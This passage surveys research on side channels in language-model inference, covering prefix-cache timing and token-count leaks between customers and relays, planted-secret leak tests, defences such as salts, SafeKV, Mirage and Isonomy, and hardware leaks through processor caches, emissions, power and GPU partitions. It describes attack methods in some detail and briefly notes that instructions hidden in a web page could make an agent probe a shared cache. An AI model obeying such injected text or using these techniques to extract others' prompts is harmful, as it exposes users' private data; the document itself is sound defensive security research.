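The audit first tested whether users could get cache hits from their own earlier prompts, then from those of others in their organisation, and finally from those of users in other organisations. Eight services cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cache among all customers.

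| Widest sharing detected | Service and model |
|---|---|
| Among all customers | OpenAI and Microsoft Azure (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small); Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton and Perplexity (Llama 3.1 8B); Replicate (Llama 3 8B) |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku); OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together; also Azure's GPT-4o mini |

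The leak shown in the laboratory also existed in commercial products, mostly at companies that host small open models. The other case was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for search. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared their caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

Response times distinguished cache hits from misses with an average precision mostly near 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some requests meant to hit the cache probably missed because the service sent them to a server that didn't hold the text. The internet added little noise. For GPT-4o mini, average precision was 0.79 using times measured from California and 0.86 using times reported by the service itself. For the embedding model, the figures were 0.78 and 0.79.

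These results are for prompts of 5,000 tokens. With very short prompts, precision fell to the level of guessing. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, so they could not reconstruct prompts. They considered the reconstruction attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to threaten real users at the time, partly because it ran without network delay and needed the cache cleared between measurements.

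The nine services with no detected caching deserve some caution. With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap D arising by chance is roughly

$$p \approx e^{-250 D^2},$$

which drops below one in a hundred million only when D exceeds about 0.27. A service that gave observers an advantage of 0.1 would almost certainly have passed. DeepSeek shows that this is a practical concern. Its replies stated how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers knew they were getting hits, yet they found no significant difference in timing. Song and colleagues did get a usable signal from DeepSeek's service, with documents two to five times as long. (DeepSeek's counts also confirmed that each user had a separate cache, as the company said.)

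Gu and colleagues notified the affected companies in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding service before the paper appeared.

### A design fact from a cache hit

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model, assuming it is a transformer, is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model's cache produced hits for prompts that began the same way but ended differently. In a decoder-only transformer, the results for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so the stored results for an opening remain valid whatever follows. In an encoder, they also depend on later tokens, so a different ending would change the results for the opening and the server could not reuse them.

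The service wasn't just returning a stored answer, because the output changed when the researchers changed the end of the prompt. Cache hits also gave slightly different numbers from misses, by about one part in 10,000 or less in each coordinate. The researchers guess that OpenAI stored the cache at lower numerical precision.

Customers can learn this kind of detail about a model's design from their own cache, so separating customers does not prevent this. But it is only one detail, and most embedding models are one of just two types.

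### Where providers drew the boundary in late 2026

According to Sun and Xiao, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had documented by October 2026 that they limited sharing to an account, which can mean an organisation, a workspace or a project. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which Xiao also worked on, reports that OpenAI separates organisations, while Anthropic's own API separates workspaces, which are subdivisions of an organisation. It gives the whole organisation as the boundary for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

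Sun and Xiao describe these limits as following the 2024 audit. That is probably right for the embedding service and some of the smaller hosts, but the audit shows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models already had the organisation boundary.

An observer within the same organisation hardly needs timing, because providers charge less for cached tokens and so report how many each request used. A colleague can send a guessed text and see how many of its tokens were cached, without having to average out server noise. Gu and colleagues considered this risk small because an organisation chooses its members and can open separate organisations for groups that shouldn't see each other's work.

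Agents weaken that argument. A company's agents may all use one account and send requests that nobody reviews. Sun and Xiao point out that instructions hidden in a web page could make one agent probe the cache for what others have sent, and that a stolen key would let an outsider do the same. Both scenarios are plausible, but they did not observe either on a commercial service.

### Whether other customers' load is visible

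Separate caches don't rule out leaks through shared queues. In laboratory tests, requests waiting behind a cache hit finished early, which revealed the hit. Sun and Xiao therefore asked whether customers of large services could detect one another's work at all, which they call load visibility.

In the test, one request carried either a very long prompt or one of 64 tokens, chosen at random. The time to first token of other short requests, sent at about the same time, was used to infer which prompt it carried. The long prompt required more computation than the cache hits of interest would save, so it should have been easier to detect than a hit. Every prompt was fresh random text, so caching could not explain the results. The long request's own timing served as a control, because the test would have proved nothing if the long prompt had been undetectable even there.

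The table shows the advantage in telling the two prompts apart, with the 95 per cent upper bound in brackets.

| Service and model | From the request's own timing | From a request sent just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.997 (0.999) | −0.004 (0.019) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.793 (0.846) | −0.010 (0.037) |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.992 (0.998) | −0.010 (0.035) |

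The other requests did no better than guessing. Measurement noise alone could have produced upper bounds as high as 0.028 for Anthropic and 0.055 to 0.072 for the other two, and all three results were lower. This negative result is much more sensitive than those from 2024, which could easily have missed an advantage of 0.1.

To get from load to cache hits, Sun and Xiao compare what other customers see with what they would see if the request had never arrived. Let Λ_hit and Λ_miss be the advantage in detecting the request's presence when it hits and when it misses. The advantage in telling a hit from a miss is then at most

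$$\Lambda_{\text{hit}} + \Lambda_{\text{miss}}.$$

If each is at most 0.037, the sum is at most 0.074. This step relies on the premise that a request is at least as visible as another on the same route if it needs at least as much computation. The experiment also used a 64-token prompt in place of no request, which seems to make little difference when compared with prompts of around 100,000 tokens.

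Nobody outside these companies knows why the load was invisible. The simplest explanation is that each company has so many servers that two requests rarely run on the same one. If so, the result depends on how requests are routed. Sun and Xiao also tried requests that opened with the same cached text as the long request. A router that takes caching into account would tend to send these to the same server, but they still saw only noise. They could not confirm where any request ran. In ordinary cloud computing, attackers have got their programs placed on a victim's machine at some expense, and the same may be possible here.

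The test covered one model per company and none of the small hosts from the 2024 audit. Haiku and Flash-Lite are cheap, heavily used lines. A model with fewer customers might run on only a few servers, so requests would share a server more often. The figures in the table measure only how long one short request waits for its first token. They don't rule out an effect on the speed of later tokens, or one that an observer could detect only by combining many requests. The result could also change as providers change their software and number of servers.

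In the control test, long prompts could nearly always be told apart from short ones by their timing at two of the three companies, even over the internet and under real load. If these services had shared caches across accounts, a cache hit on a text of that length would probably have been just as easy to detect. The separation between accounts is therefore what protects customers from direct timing of the cache, and any arrangement that puts several customers in one account removes that protection.

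### Relays put many customers behind one account

A relay sells access to many companies' models through one interface. It checks its customers' API keys, pays the model providers and usually forwards requests with its own credentials. The relay OpenRouter reports processing more than 200 trillion tokens a month and having 10 million users. If two rival firms use the same relay, each has its own API key and bill, but the model provider may treat them as one customer and let them share a cache.

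Sun and colleagues tested five open-source relay programs connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. At both providers, all five let customers who shared a credential read from each other's cache entries.

The researchers used two customer accounts that they controlled and relied on the reported count of cached tokens instead of timing. In every audit of this kind, a count of zero may mean that the cache is isolated or that the text never entered it. To distinguish the two, the researchers had the first account repeat its own request, which showed whether caching had worked. They also had the second account send an unrelated text, which should never produce a cache hit.

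An audit of OpenRouter tested the most used model listings in one week, covering 80.5 per cent of the eligible traffic. It found cache hits between accounts for 12 of 28 listings, and those 12 carried 33.7 per cent of the volume. An earlier study, CacheProbe, had also found such hits on OpenRouter, but not when customers supplied their own provider keys.

A relay can't keep all its customers' cache entries separate just by opening more accounts. OpenAI doesn't offer additional organisations through self-service, and Anthropic allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. A relay with thousands of customers will have to put some of them in the same organisation or workspace unless it finds another way to separate their entries. Some relays also buy from other relays, which may overwrite the labels the first relay put on its customers' requests.

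As in the laboratory tests, a cache hit doesn't reveal who sent the text, but it could confirm that a supposedly leaked system prompt is genuine. Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, which was 256 or 1,024 tokens on the routes that Sun and colleagues observed. This minimum appears to protect short private messages, but it does little for agents' requests, because the private part follows long instructions that are often public. All 17 public openings that the researchers collected from three coding agents exceeded 1,024 tokens.

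On one commercial route, the researchers went beyond known texts and recovered eight consecutive positions of an invented target. The target carried 16 bits of information, so it was one of 65,536 possibilities. An ordinary sentence carries far more, and the recovery required a route with precise counts and stable behaviour. But Gu and colleagues could not recover a single token in 2024, so the gap between laboratory and practice has narrowed. Rate limits, routing and cost still hinder longer recoveries. Sun and colleagues sensibly decline to count these as security controls, since a provider might relax any of them to improve its service.

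Sun and Xiao cite a 2026 study by Ji, Wei and colleagues that introduces CacheTracer, a method that uses prefix-cache side channels to uncover hidden dependencies among API resellers. Customers might want such a tool because they can't tell from a reseller's invoice who else handles their prompts.

### How deployed conditions differ from the laboratory

| Condition | In most laboratory tests | On commercial services |
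|---|---|---|
| Who shares a cache | Observer and target, by design | One organisation, workspace or project; all of a relay's customers if it pools them |
| Number of servers | One to a few | Unknown, probably very many for popular models |
| Other traffic | Set by the experimenter | Unknown and always changing |
| Shortest text that can produce a hit | Often 1 to 16 tokens | 256 or 1,024 tokens on the relay routes tested |
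| How the observer recognises a hit | Delay or order of answers | Delay, or an exact count in the reply |
| Repeating a measurement | The experimenter may clear the cache | The observer's own request may have created the entry |

Some of these differences favour the attacker. A relay that pools its customers restores the most important laboratory condition, a shared cache, and the exact count of cached tokens gives a cleaner signal than most laboratory timings. The leak through queues also requires the observer and the target to use the same server, and neither a relay account nor the token count ensures that.

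### Planted secrets and ordinary theft

Prompts also leak in much simpler ways. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, describes a test by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos. Between July and November, his team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing fake secrets. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each secret, such as a key to an empty Amazon cloud account or a unique web address, went to one provider in one prompt. Anyone who used a secret therefore showed Moore's team which provider had leaked it.

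Attackers had broken into at least three hosting providers, and none knew until Moore told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took about 200 Amazon keys in a few short periods in late October, along with every other request the team sent during those periods. German coverage quotes *Three breaches, endless leaks* at length, and *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) adds that some stolen keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers must have been reading traffic as it arrived.

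In two of the three breaches, stolen requests had a "zero data retention" setting, which customers use to ask the provider not to store their prompts. This setting gives little protection against an intruder who copies prompts as they pass through.

Other leaks required no break-in. According to Faisal, several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging. Between July and October, one Chinese AI lab opened the secret web addresses in over half of the prompts it received from the team. The share was about two thirds for prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Another address appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat 24 days after the team sent it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. OpenRouter said its own systems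 had not been compromised.

A customer's risk depends on which hosts handle its requests, so the overall rate of 200 keys out of two million prompts, or one in 10,000, doesn't measure it. For customers of a breached host, theft was nearly certain while the thieves were collecting prompts. Moore's method also misses thieves who only read the prompts they steal. It could reveal little about side channels, because guessing a long random key through cache hits is hopeless even on a leaky service. It does show that in 2026 an attacker could get whole prompts in plain text from some hosts, whereas the best cache audit recovered 16 bits.

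Neither the audits nor the published accounts of Moore's test describe anyone outside research using a side channel against an inference service. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an attacker who times a cache sends ordinary, paid requests and the victim's answers arrive as usual.

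## Protecting shared caches

A provider that shares a prefix cache can limit the leak by restricting which customers share cached text, delaying responses, or reacting to suspicious requests. Restricting sharing makes the server reprocess text it has already cached. Delaying responses uses no GPU time but makes customers wait. Reacting to suspicious requests adds almost no overhead until the provider detects one, but by then the observer has already learned something.

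### Salts and account isolation

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the engine's documentation, describes the cache salt, which limits sharing to requests with the same value, as an optional field in each request. A whole company can use one salt, or each user, conversation or even single request can have its own. SGLang and the hosting company Fireworks offer the same control, according to Sun and Xiao, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit sharing to an account.

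The leak that salts prevent is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities. MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates it 2.6 out of 10, or "low", because the attack is complex and exposes limited information. Such a score does not account for what the prompts contain, so a hospital could reasonably treat the same leak as more serious.

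Adding a salt to a fingerprint does not slow a service, but losing the shared entries does, so the claim in vLLM's documentation that salting protects users "without compromising performance" is only partly true. The size of the loss depends on whether customers mostly repeat their own text or each other's. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* found a reuse rate of 31 per cent within users and 9 per cent between users in one collection of long chats. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, all the reuse was between users, at 63 per cent. Giving each user a separate cache lengthened the time to first token by 2 to 9 per cent on a 13-billion-parameter model, much less than on the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier.

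The delay added by separate caches depends even more on load. Yan and Zhang had 64 customers send requests with the same opening to an 8-billion-parameter model. At 8 requests a second, separate caches added 2 milliseconds to the time to first token. At 16 a second, close to the server's capacity, separate caches raised that time from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds because the repeated prefill work filled the queue.

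### SafeKV: sharing only harmless text

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* presents SafeKV, a system that tries to isolate only sensitive text. Each new cache block is initially private to the user who created it, and the server shares it only if background checks find no sensitive content. Fixed patterns catch items such as email addresses and identity numbers, and a language model with 1 billion parameters checks what the patterns let through. If the small model is unsure, the large model that the service already runs checks the text along with the recent conversation. A slow check delays sharing but not the user's answer.

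In tests in four languages, the patterns alone were 37 to 39 per cent accurate and the small model was about 97 per cent accurate. On longer prompts, where a sentence may be sensitive only because of what came before it, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50 per cent, while that of the large model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90 per cent. Fewer than 8 per cent of requests reached the large model.

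With SafeKV, on average, there were more than 94 per cent of test periods in which an observer could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text. In long chats with DeepSeek-R1, the time to first token was 34 per cent longer with SafeKV than with unprotected sharing, and 118 per cent longer with full isolation. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of full isolation.

A secret slips through if every check misses it. The probability of this is

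$$P_{\text{leak}} = \alpha_1 \, \alpha_2 \, \alpha_3 ,$$

where each α is the share of secrets that a check misses among those that got past the earlier ones. The product looks reassuringly small, but the large model sees only the doubtful cases. If the small model confidently calls a secret harmless, nothing checks it again, and α₃ is in effect 1 for that secret.

Once the server shares a misclassified secret, other customers can detect it as easily as if there were no defence. SafeKV limits the damage by monitoring how many different users hit each block and how often, and it makes a block private again if the pattern looks like probing. In one test, the observer could then do no better than guess. The trigger is unclear, because the monitor reacts to an unusually high ratio of users to hits in the paper's design section but to a low one in its security analysis. In either case the monitor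 needs some hits before it can react, and somebody may need only one to confirm that a known document is in the cache.

Cache hits on harmless text can also reveal private information. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao point out that a program may retrieve a public document because of a private question, so a cache hit on the document reveals something about the question.

Another tested design learns from use which blocks to isolate. It serves the first hit from another account as usual and truncates later ones. An observer detected the first hit with an advantage of 0.98. The markers that the server kept to recognise later hits also leaked information, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

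### Mirage: delaying answers after repeated guesses

An observer can average out random delays over several requests, although adding them to every response seems simpler than classifying text. Sun and Xiao calculated that cutting the observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server would take average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on what the observer measures. Holding every response until a common release time hides cache hits but slows the service for everyone.

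Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, delays only responses that may be part of an attack. Somebody who is reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same opening, and ordinary users rarely do. Mirage therefore keeps a score for each sensitive opening and each logged-in user. Anonymous users share one score. With the default settings, a request t seconds after the previous one changes the score to

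$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\,t}\, S_{\text{old}} + n ,$$

where n is 1 if the continuation is new and 0 if it is a repeat. The first new continuation brings the score to 1, which is still allowed. A second one soon afterwards brings it to nearly 2 and triggers a lockdown. From 2, the score takes about 138 seconds without new guesses to fall back to 1.

During a lockdown, the GPU still uses the cache and runs at full speed, but the gateway delays the response. It estimates how long a slow cache miss, at about the 97th percentile, would take under the current load, and holds the first token until then. It delays every later token by the same amount; otherwise, the tokens produced in the meantime would come out in a burst and reveal the cache hit. Mirage also shuffles responses that are ready at about the same time, because some engines answer correct guesses first.

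Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of guesses k that an observer needs:

$$k \ge \frac{H - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2(M-1)}{C} .$$

H is the observer's uncertainty about the secret in bits, M is the number of possible values, ε is the accepted chance of a wrong final answer, h(ε) is the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability ε, and C is the most information one guess can reveal. If ε is close to zero, the bound simplifies to H/C. If each guess reveals at most one bit, a 16-bit secret therefore takes at least 16 guesses. It usually takes far more, because most wrong guesses rule out only one candidate. The bound is lower if the delay also shows how much of the prompt matched.

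This helps only when the attacker doesn't already know the text. An attacker checking whether a particular document is in the cache has at most one bit to learn, and can learn it with one guess.

During a lockdown, C shrinks to whatever difference the delay fails to hide. Yan and Zhang estimate this at about 0.06 bits, which raises the minimum for the 16-bit secret to 1 + 15/0.06 = 251 guesses. But their estimate comes from their smallest model. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a classifier that used the gaps between tokens scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. The same conversion turns that score into 0.26 bits and a minimum of about 59 guesses, and a better classifier might lower that minimum further.

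On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rates of three published attacks compared with no protection. The rate fell from 92 to 0.2 per cent for Song and colleagues' attack, from 59 to 0.4 per cent for Zheng and colleagues', and from 69 to 0 per cent for Wang and colleagues'. Answers to ordinary public prompts took at most 1.5 per cent longer to start. In the test with 64 customers near the server's capacity, the time to first token with Mirage was 611 milliseconds, about a third of the time with separate caches.

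Mirage leaves the first guess unprotected so that the first legitimate user gets a fast answer, in 150 milliseconds instead of 417 on the 8-billion-parameter model. An attacker learns very little about a long random secret from one guess, but may learn a lot about a medical form with a few likely diagnoses.

An observer could also wait for the score to fade. In a test that reset the score before every guess and kept the target text in the cache throughout, the observer picked the right candidate 76.5 per cent of the time, against about 0.5 per cent by chance. Yan and Zhang treat this as an upper limit because a busy server would normally discard the text during the wait, and success stayed at chance level without those artificial conditions. Their argument is weaker for a provider that keeps cache entries for many hours, which would have to make the score fade more slowly or delay the first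 guess as well.

Mirage can also mistake harmless requests for attacks. When Yan and Zhang used one score for all users, it delayed 93 per cent of the harmless requests in a test where many people asked different questions about the same text. The delay was short, 87 milliseconds instead of 25. Giving each user a separate score removed the false alarms in a simulation, but it also gives an observer another unprotected guess with each new account. Sun and Xiao raise this objection to every defence that reacts account by account.

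### Isonomy: releasing a hit when the miss would have finished

Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao built on vLLM, protects against the first guess too. By default it isolates each request from all others, even those from the same account, although requests can join a common sharing group. The server still keeps one cache for everybody. If a request matches text cached from outside its group, the engine reuses that text, but a release controller holds the response until it would have been ready without the cache hit.

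Sun and Xiao call this imaginary slower request the miss twin. It arrives at the same moment and has the same text, but can use only its own group's cache. The reported token counts and the bill follow the twin as well, so the customer gets no discount for the hidden hit. If Z is the time at which the first token leaves, the aim is

$$\mathrm{TV}(Z_{\text{hit}}, Z_{\text{miss}}) \le \varepsilon ,$$

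which means that no method of reading that one time can have an advantage above ε.

The controller first has to work out which server the twin would have used. Routers give priority to servers that already hold the text, so a hit may run on one server when the miss would have queued on another. When Sun and Xiao estimated the twin's time on the server that held the text, the upper bound on the observer's advantage was 0.433, well above the 0.116 that noise could explain. When they used the correct server for the twin, the bound was 0.074. Mirage bases its delay on the server that handles the hit, so Sun and Xiao judge its design secure only on a single server.

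Isonomy's prediction mode reconstructs the steps that the twin would have needed and estimates their duration, with a typical error of 2.2 to 2.4 milliseconds per step. It releases the response at

$$Z = \max(Y,\; B + \gamma) ,$$

where Y is the time at which the response is really ready, B the twin's predicted time and γ a random margin. Misses pass through the same gate, so that a small prediction error doesn't separate them from hits. In one workload, the gate held hits for 340 milliseconds on average and misses for 19.

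The execution mode follows the twin's schedule. It reserves the places in the engine's steps that the skipped work would have filled, and uses them to process waiting requests. If no request fits, the engine computes dummy tokens. The engine sends the response when the reserved work is finished. This avoids having to predict the release time but wastes a lot of computation. In one workload, 39 per cent of all tokens computed were dummies. Throughput was only 1.07 to 1.26 times that of a server that reused nothing.

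Sun and Xiao tested both modes on two to eight servers. An observer who timed a guess had an estimated advantage of at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The result is less certain for cached texts of 16,384 tokens than for those of 7,168, because the longer texts had fewer trials. For the longer texts, the test would have treated upper bounds of 0.18 to 0.23 as noise, so it could have missed a moderate leak.

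In a workload where customers mostly repeated their own text, Isonomy's prediction mode kept 98.4% of unprotected throughput, compared with 94.5% for account isolation. Where customers often used the same documents as other accounts, it kept 97.7%, compared with 80.2%. Isonomy's policy is also stricter, because account isolation does not separate requests within an account. The advantage over account isolation may not carry over to very large services. For 4,096 servers with a lot of repeated text, Sun and Xiao estimate that the prediction mode would keep about 85% of unprotected throughput.

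Mixture-of-experts models needed an adjustment because the duration of a step also depends on the text. Without it, an observer's advantage in distinguishing the execution mode was 0.71 to 0.87 on a lightly loaded server. Filling the reserved places with copies of the cached text, which use the same experts, reduced the advantage to at most 0.034.

### When hiding the hit is enough

Isonomy changes the timing of the request that hits the cache but does not try to mask the hit's effect on requests queued behind it. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao had found that this kind of defence fails in the laboratory, because the queued requests finish early and reveal the hit. The two findings can both be right. Which one applies depends on whether one request measurably changes the timing of unrelated requests that the observer can see.

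Sun and Xiao turn this condition into a bound. Let p_hit be the probability that sending the request changes anything the observer sees in its other requests when the text is cached, and p_miss the same probability when it is not. If the request's own timing stays ε-secure even when the observer also sees the other requests, the total advantage is at most

$$\varepsilon + p_{\text{hit}} + p_{\text{miss}} .$$

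On one busy laboratory server, a request delays nearly everything behind it, so p_hit and p_miss are both close to 1 and the bound provides no guarantee. Both may be close to zero on a service with so many machines that two requests rarely meet on the same one. The tests on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google found no visible load, which supports the view that their services are like this. However, the tests measured how well other requests reveal the load on their own, and p_hit and p_miss can be larger than that.

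Nobody has yet shown both low leakage and invisible load on the same system. The low-leakage result comes from a cluster of at most eight servers, and in the earlier experiments four servers with cache-aware routing did not hide the load. The invisible-load result comes from commercial services that do not run Isonomy. A small host should assume that its load is visible until it has tested this, and a large one would need to repeat the test after changing its routing or capacity. Invisible load is also compatible with the limit on what customers can gain from sharing, because that limit loosens as more accounts share a text.

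The table compares the defences. The throughput figures for account isolation and Isonomy come from the same tests, but the other figures come from different models and attacks.

| Defence | Remaining leak | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt or cache per account | None through the cache between accounts; requests within an account remain exposed | Throughput falls to 0.945 or 0.802 of unprotected sharing | Everyone in the account trusts one another |
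| SafeKV | Hits on sensitive text detectable in up to 6% of periods on average; misclassified secrets exposed until the monitor reacts | First token 12–34% later than with unprotected sharing in long chats on two large models | The checks recognise secrets |
| Mirage | Three attacks succeed in at most 0.4% of cases; the first guess is unprotected | At most 1.5% on public prompts; about 270 ms during a lockdown in one test | One server, an unknown secret, and cache entries that don't outlast the score |
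| Isonomy, prediction mode | Estimated advantage of at most 0.07 | Throughput of 0.977–0.984; up to 0.25 s added to the 90th-percentile wait | Invisible load and predictable step times |
| Isonomy, execution mode | Estimated advantage of at most 0.07 | Throughput below that of account isolation | Invisible load and enough waiting requests to fill the gaps |

For services that need isolation, Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another. The provider often can't identify these groups, because a relay with thousands of customers or a company with several teams may appear as a single account. The relay or the application would have to pass the engine a key for each group. Smaller groups reduce cache reuse, but not always by much. In one of the workloads used to test Isonomy, 89 per cent of the reusable tokens came from the same conversation, so even a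 separate salt for every conversation would have preserved most of the savings.

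## Processor caches, power draw and radio emissions

Salts and delayed responses limit what customers can learn about one another through a service, but they don't stop someone who can run a program on the same machine or hold a probe near it. That person may want the text of a conversation or the model itself. Stealing a model can mean identifying which known model is running, inferring its architecture, recovering some of its weights, or copying all of them. By late 2026, researchers had done the first three on small models but had not come close to recovering all the weights of a language model.

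### Text in the processor cache

A language model works with numbers, so the software has to convert tokens on the way in and on the way out. Both conversions use a table. On the way in, the model replaces token number t with row t of an embedding table W, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary:

$$E = W[t].$$

When the processor reads a row of the embedding table, it copies the row into its cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Another program that shares the memory holding the table can time its own reads to detect which rows were just used. The row number identifies the token, so this leak reveals words directly.

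Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, tested the leak on Llama, Gemma and other models that people run on their own computers. Their spy program ran on the same computer without special privileges and never contacted the model. With llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models, the reconstructed answers had an average edit distance of 5.2 per cent from the originals, or about one wrong character in twenty. For prompts, the figure was 17.3 per cent. Answers are easier to reconstruct because the model looks up each new token separately, which reveals the order of the tokens. It looks up the tokens of a prompt almost simultaneously, so the researchers trained a language model to work out their order from context.

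The leak exists only if the main processor (CPU), rather than the GPU, does the lookup. Gao and colleagues describe CPU lookup as the default in mainstream local software. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Detokenization Leaks*, saying that the lookup stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, a case they consider common.

They therefore studied the conversion of output tokens to text, which normally happens on the CPU whatever the model. The model produces a token number, and the software looks up the matching text in a second table. Each token's text has its own location in memory, which stays the same while the program runs. The spy program doesn't share this table, so it can only detect which areas of the cache a lookup disturbs, and many tokens disturb the same areas. The researchers again used a language model to choose the most likely text.

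This attack needs more access in other respects. The spy program has to run on the same physical core as the victim, which simultaneous multithreading, a common feature, allows by letting one core run two programs at once. It also has to send the model its own prompts beforehand to learn the patterns. On a laptop and a desktop, the attack succeeded on the openings of 55 to 62 per cent of general chat answers from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and 26 to 45 per cent of those from Llama 3. Llama's vocabulary is about four times as large, so more of its tokens look alike in the cache.

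The definition of success was generous. One reconstruction counted even though it replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi, and got only the rest of the sentence, about shared symptoms such as fatigue, right. At most 45 per cent of openings in general chat and 63 per cent in medical conversations were reconstructed with a meaning very close to the original.

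The success rate also fell under more realistic conditions. It was 38 per cent for Phi-3-mini and 32 per cent for Llama 3 on a newer Intel processor, which blurs the signal by fetching extra data in advance. On a live installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it was 30 per cent, about half the rate in the comparable controlled test.

Both attacks require a hostile program on the machine that runs the model. That is a realistic danger on a personal computer, where people install apps and editor plug-ins freely. It is much less likely on a large provider's inference servers if they run only the provider's own software.

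### Radio emissions from a small device

An observer near the machine can collect information without running a program on it, because the chip's radio emissions vary with the numbers it processes. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe close to the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and recorded its emissions while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

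They traced the leak to the last large calculation before each token. The model summarises the text so far in a list h of 2,048 numbers, then multiplies it by a matrix U with one row for each of 128,256 tokens:

$$z = U h.$$

The result z contains a score for every token, and the software uses these scores to choose the next token. The emissions during this step depend on h, so they carry information about both the next token and the prompt.

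When choosing among 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", the observer was correct 97.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. A second method estimated h and used it to rank the entire vocabulary. It picked the correct token 94.3 per cent of the time for words in its training data. For other words, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67 per cent of cases, and its median rank was 54, which greatly narrows the choice but doesn't identify the word. The researchers also used the estimated h to reconstruct the general meaning of prompts.

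The test conditions favoured the attack. In the main dataset, the model always followed the same instruction and produced the sensitive word as its second token, and the researchers had more than 2,400 recordings of each word. The processor ran at a fixed speed, and a signal from the board marked the start of the calculation, which a real eavesdropper would have to find without it.

Power draw can reveal private information even when every calculation follows the same schedule. Fu and colleagues programmed a small chip to run part of a recurrent model's calculation with identical steps for every user, so only the stored numbers differed. They used the chip's power draw to infer which of four private conditions each of 64 users had, and were right for 49, compared with about 16 expected from random guessing.

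### Power readings and model design

Ordinary programs can read a GPU's power draw and temperature without a probe. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. Larger models draw more power and heat the chip faster. In the translation models, which made up much of the test, power also rose in steps as the output grew longer.

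The researchers identified the family of a language model with 95 per cent accuracy and that of an image model with 91 per cent. Each language model was one of eight public models with up to about 3 billion parameters. The researchers also report 100 per cent accuracy for design details such as the number of layers and attention heads, but the classifier chose among configurations from its training data, so it could not have described an unfamiliar design. They let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording. They report that accuracy stayed above 89 per cent with other programs running.

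Knowing a model's design can also help an attacker fool it. The researchers used what they had learned about the image models to build substitutes, then found altered images that fooled the originals 93 per cent of the time. An attacker who only wants design details may not need access to the machine, since timing measurements made remotely can reveal some of them.

### Partitions on a shared GPU

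NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets cloud companies divide one GPU among customers, giving each partition its own processors, cache and memory. An H100 can have up to seven partitions. Researchers have repeatedly found parts that the partitions still share, although NVIDIA presents the separation as a security boundary.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that partitions in the first generation of MIG shared a cache for translating memory addresses. Two cooperating programs could use it as a covert channel at more than 25,000 bits a second. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that information could also cross partitions through the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

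NVIDIA's second generation of MIG was meant to support confidential computing. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) tested it on an H100 and confirmed that one partition couldn't push another's data out of the cache. But the paper also found a leak through memory barriers, commands that make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. A barrier in one partition slows certain reads in the others. A GPU program triggers barriers whenever it launches a new piece of work, and the timing of these launches differs between language models, so an observer in another partition could tell which model was running. The timing also differs between prefill and decode, so the observer could estimate how long each lasted and the number of input and output tokens.

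The newer GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU in one module and automatically moves frequently used data to the GPU's memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that partitions share both the counters that track this use and the driver software that moves the data, so one tenant's activity delays the movement of another's data. An observer in a neighbouring partition used these delays to identify which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the researchers trained the classifier at one cloud provider and tested it at another, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing.

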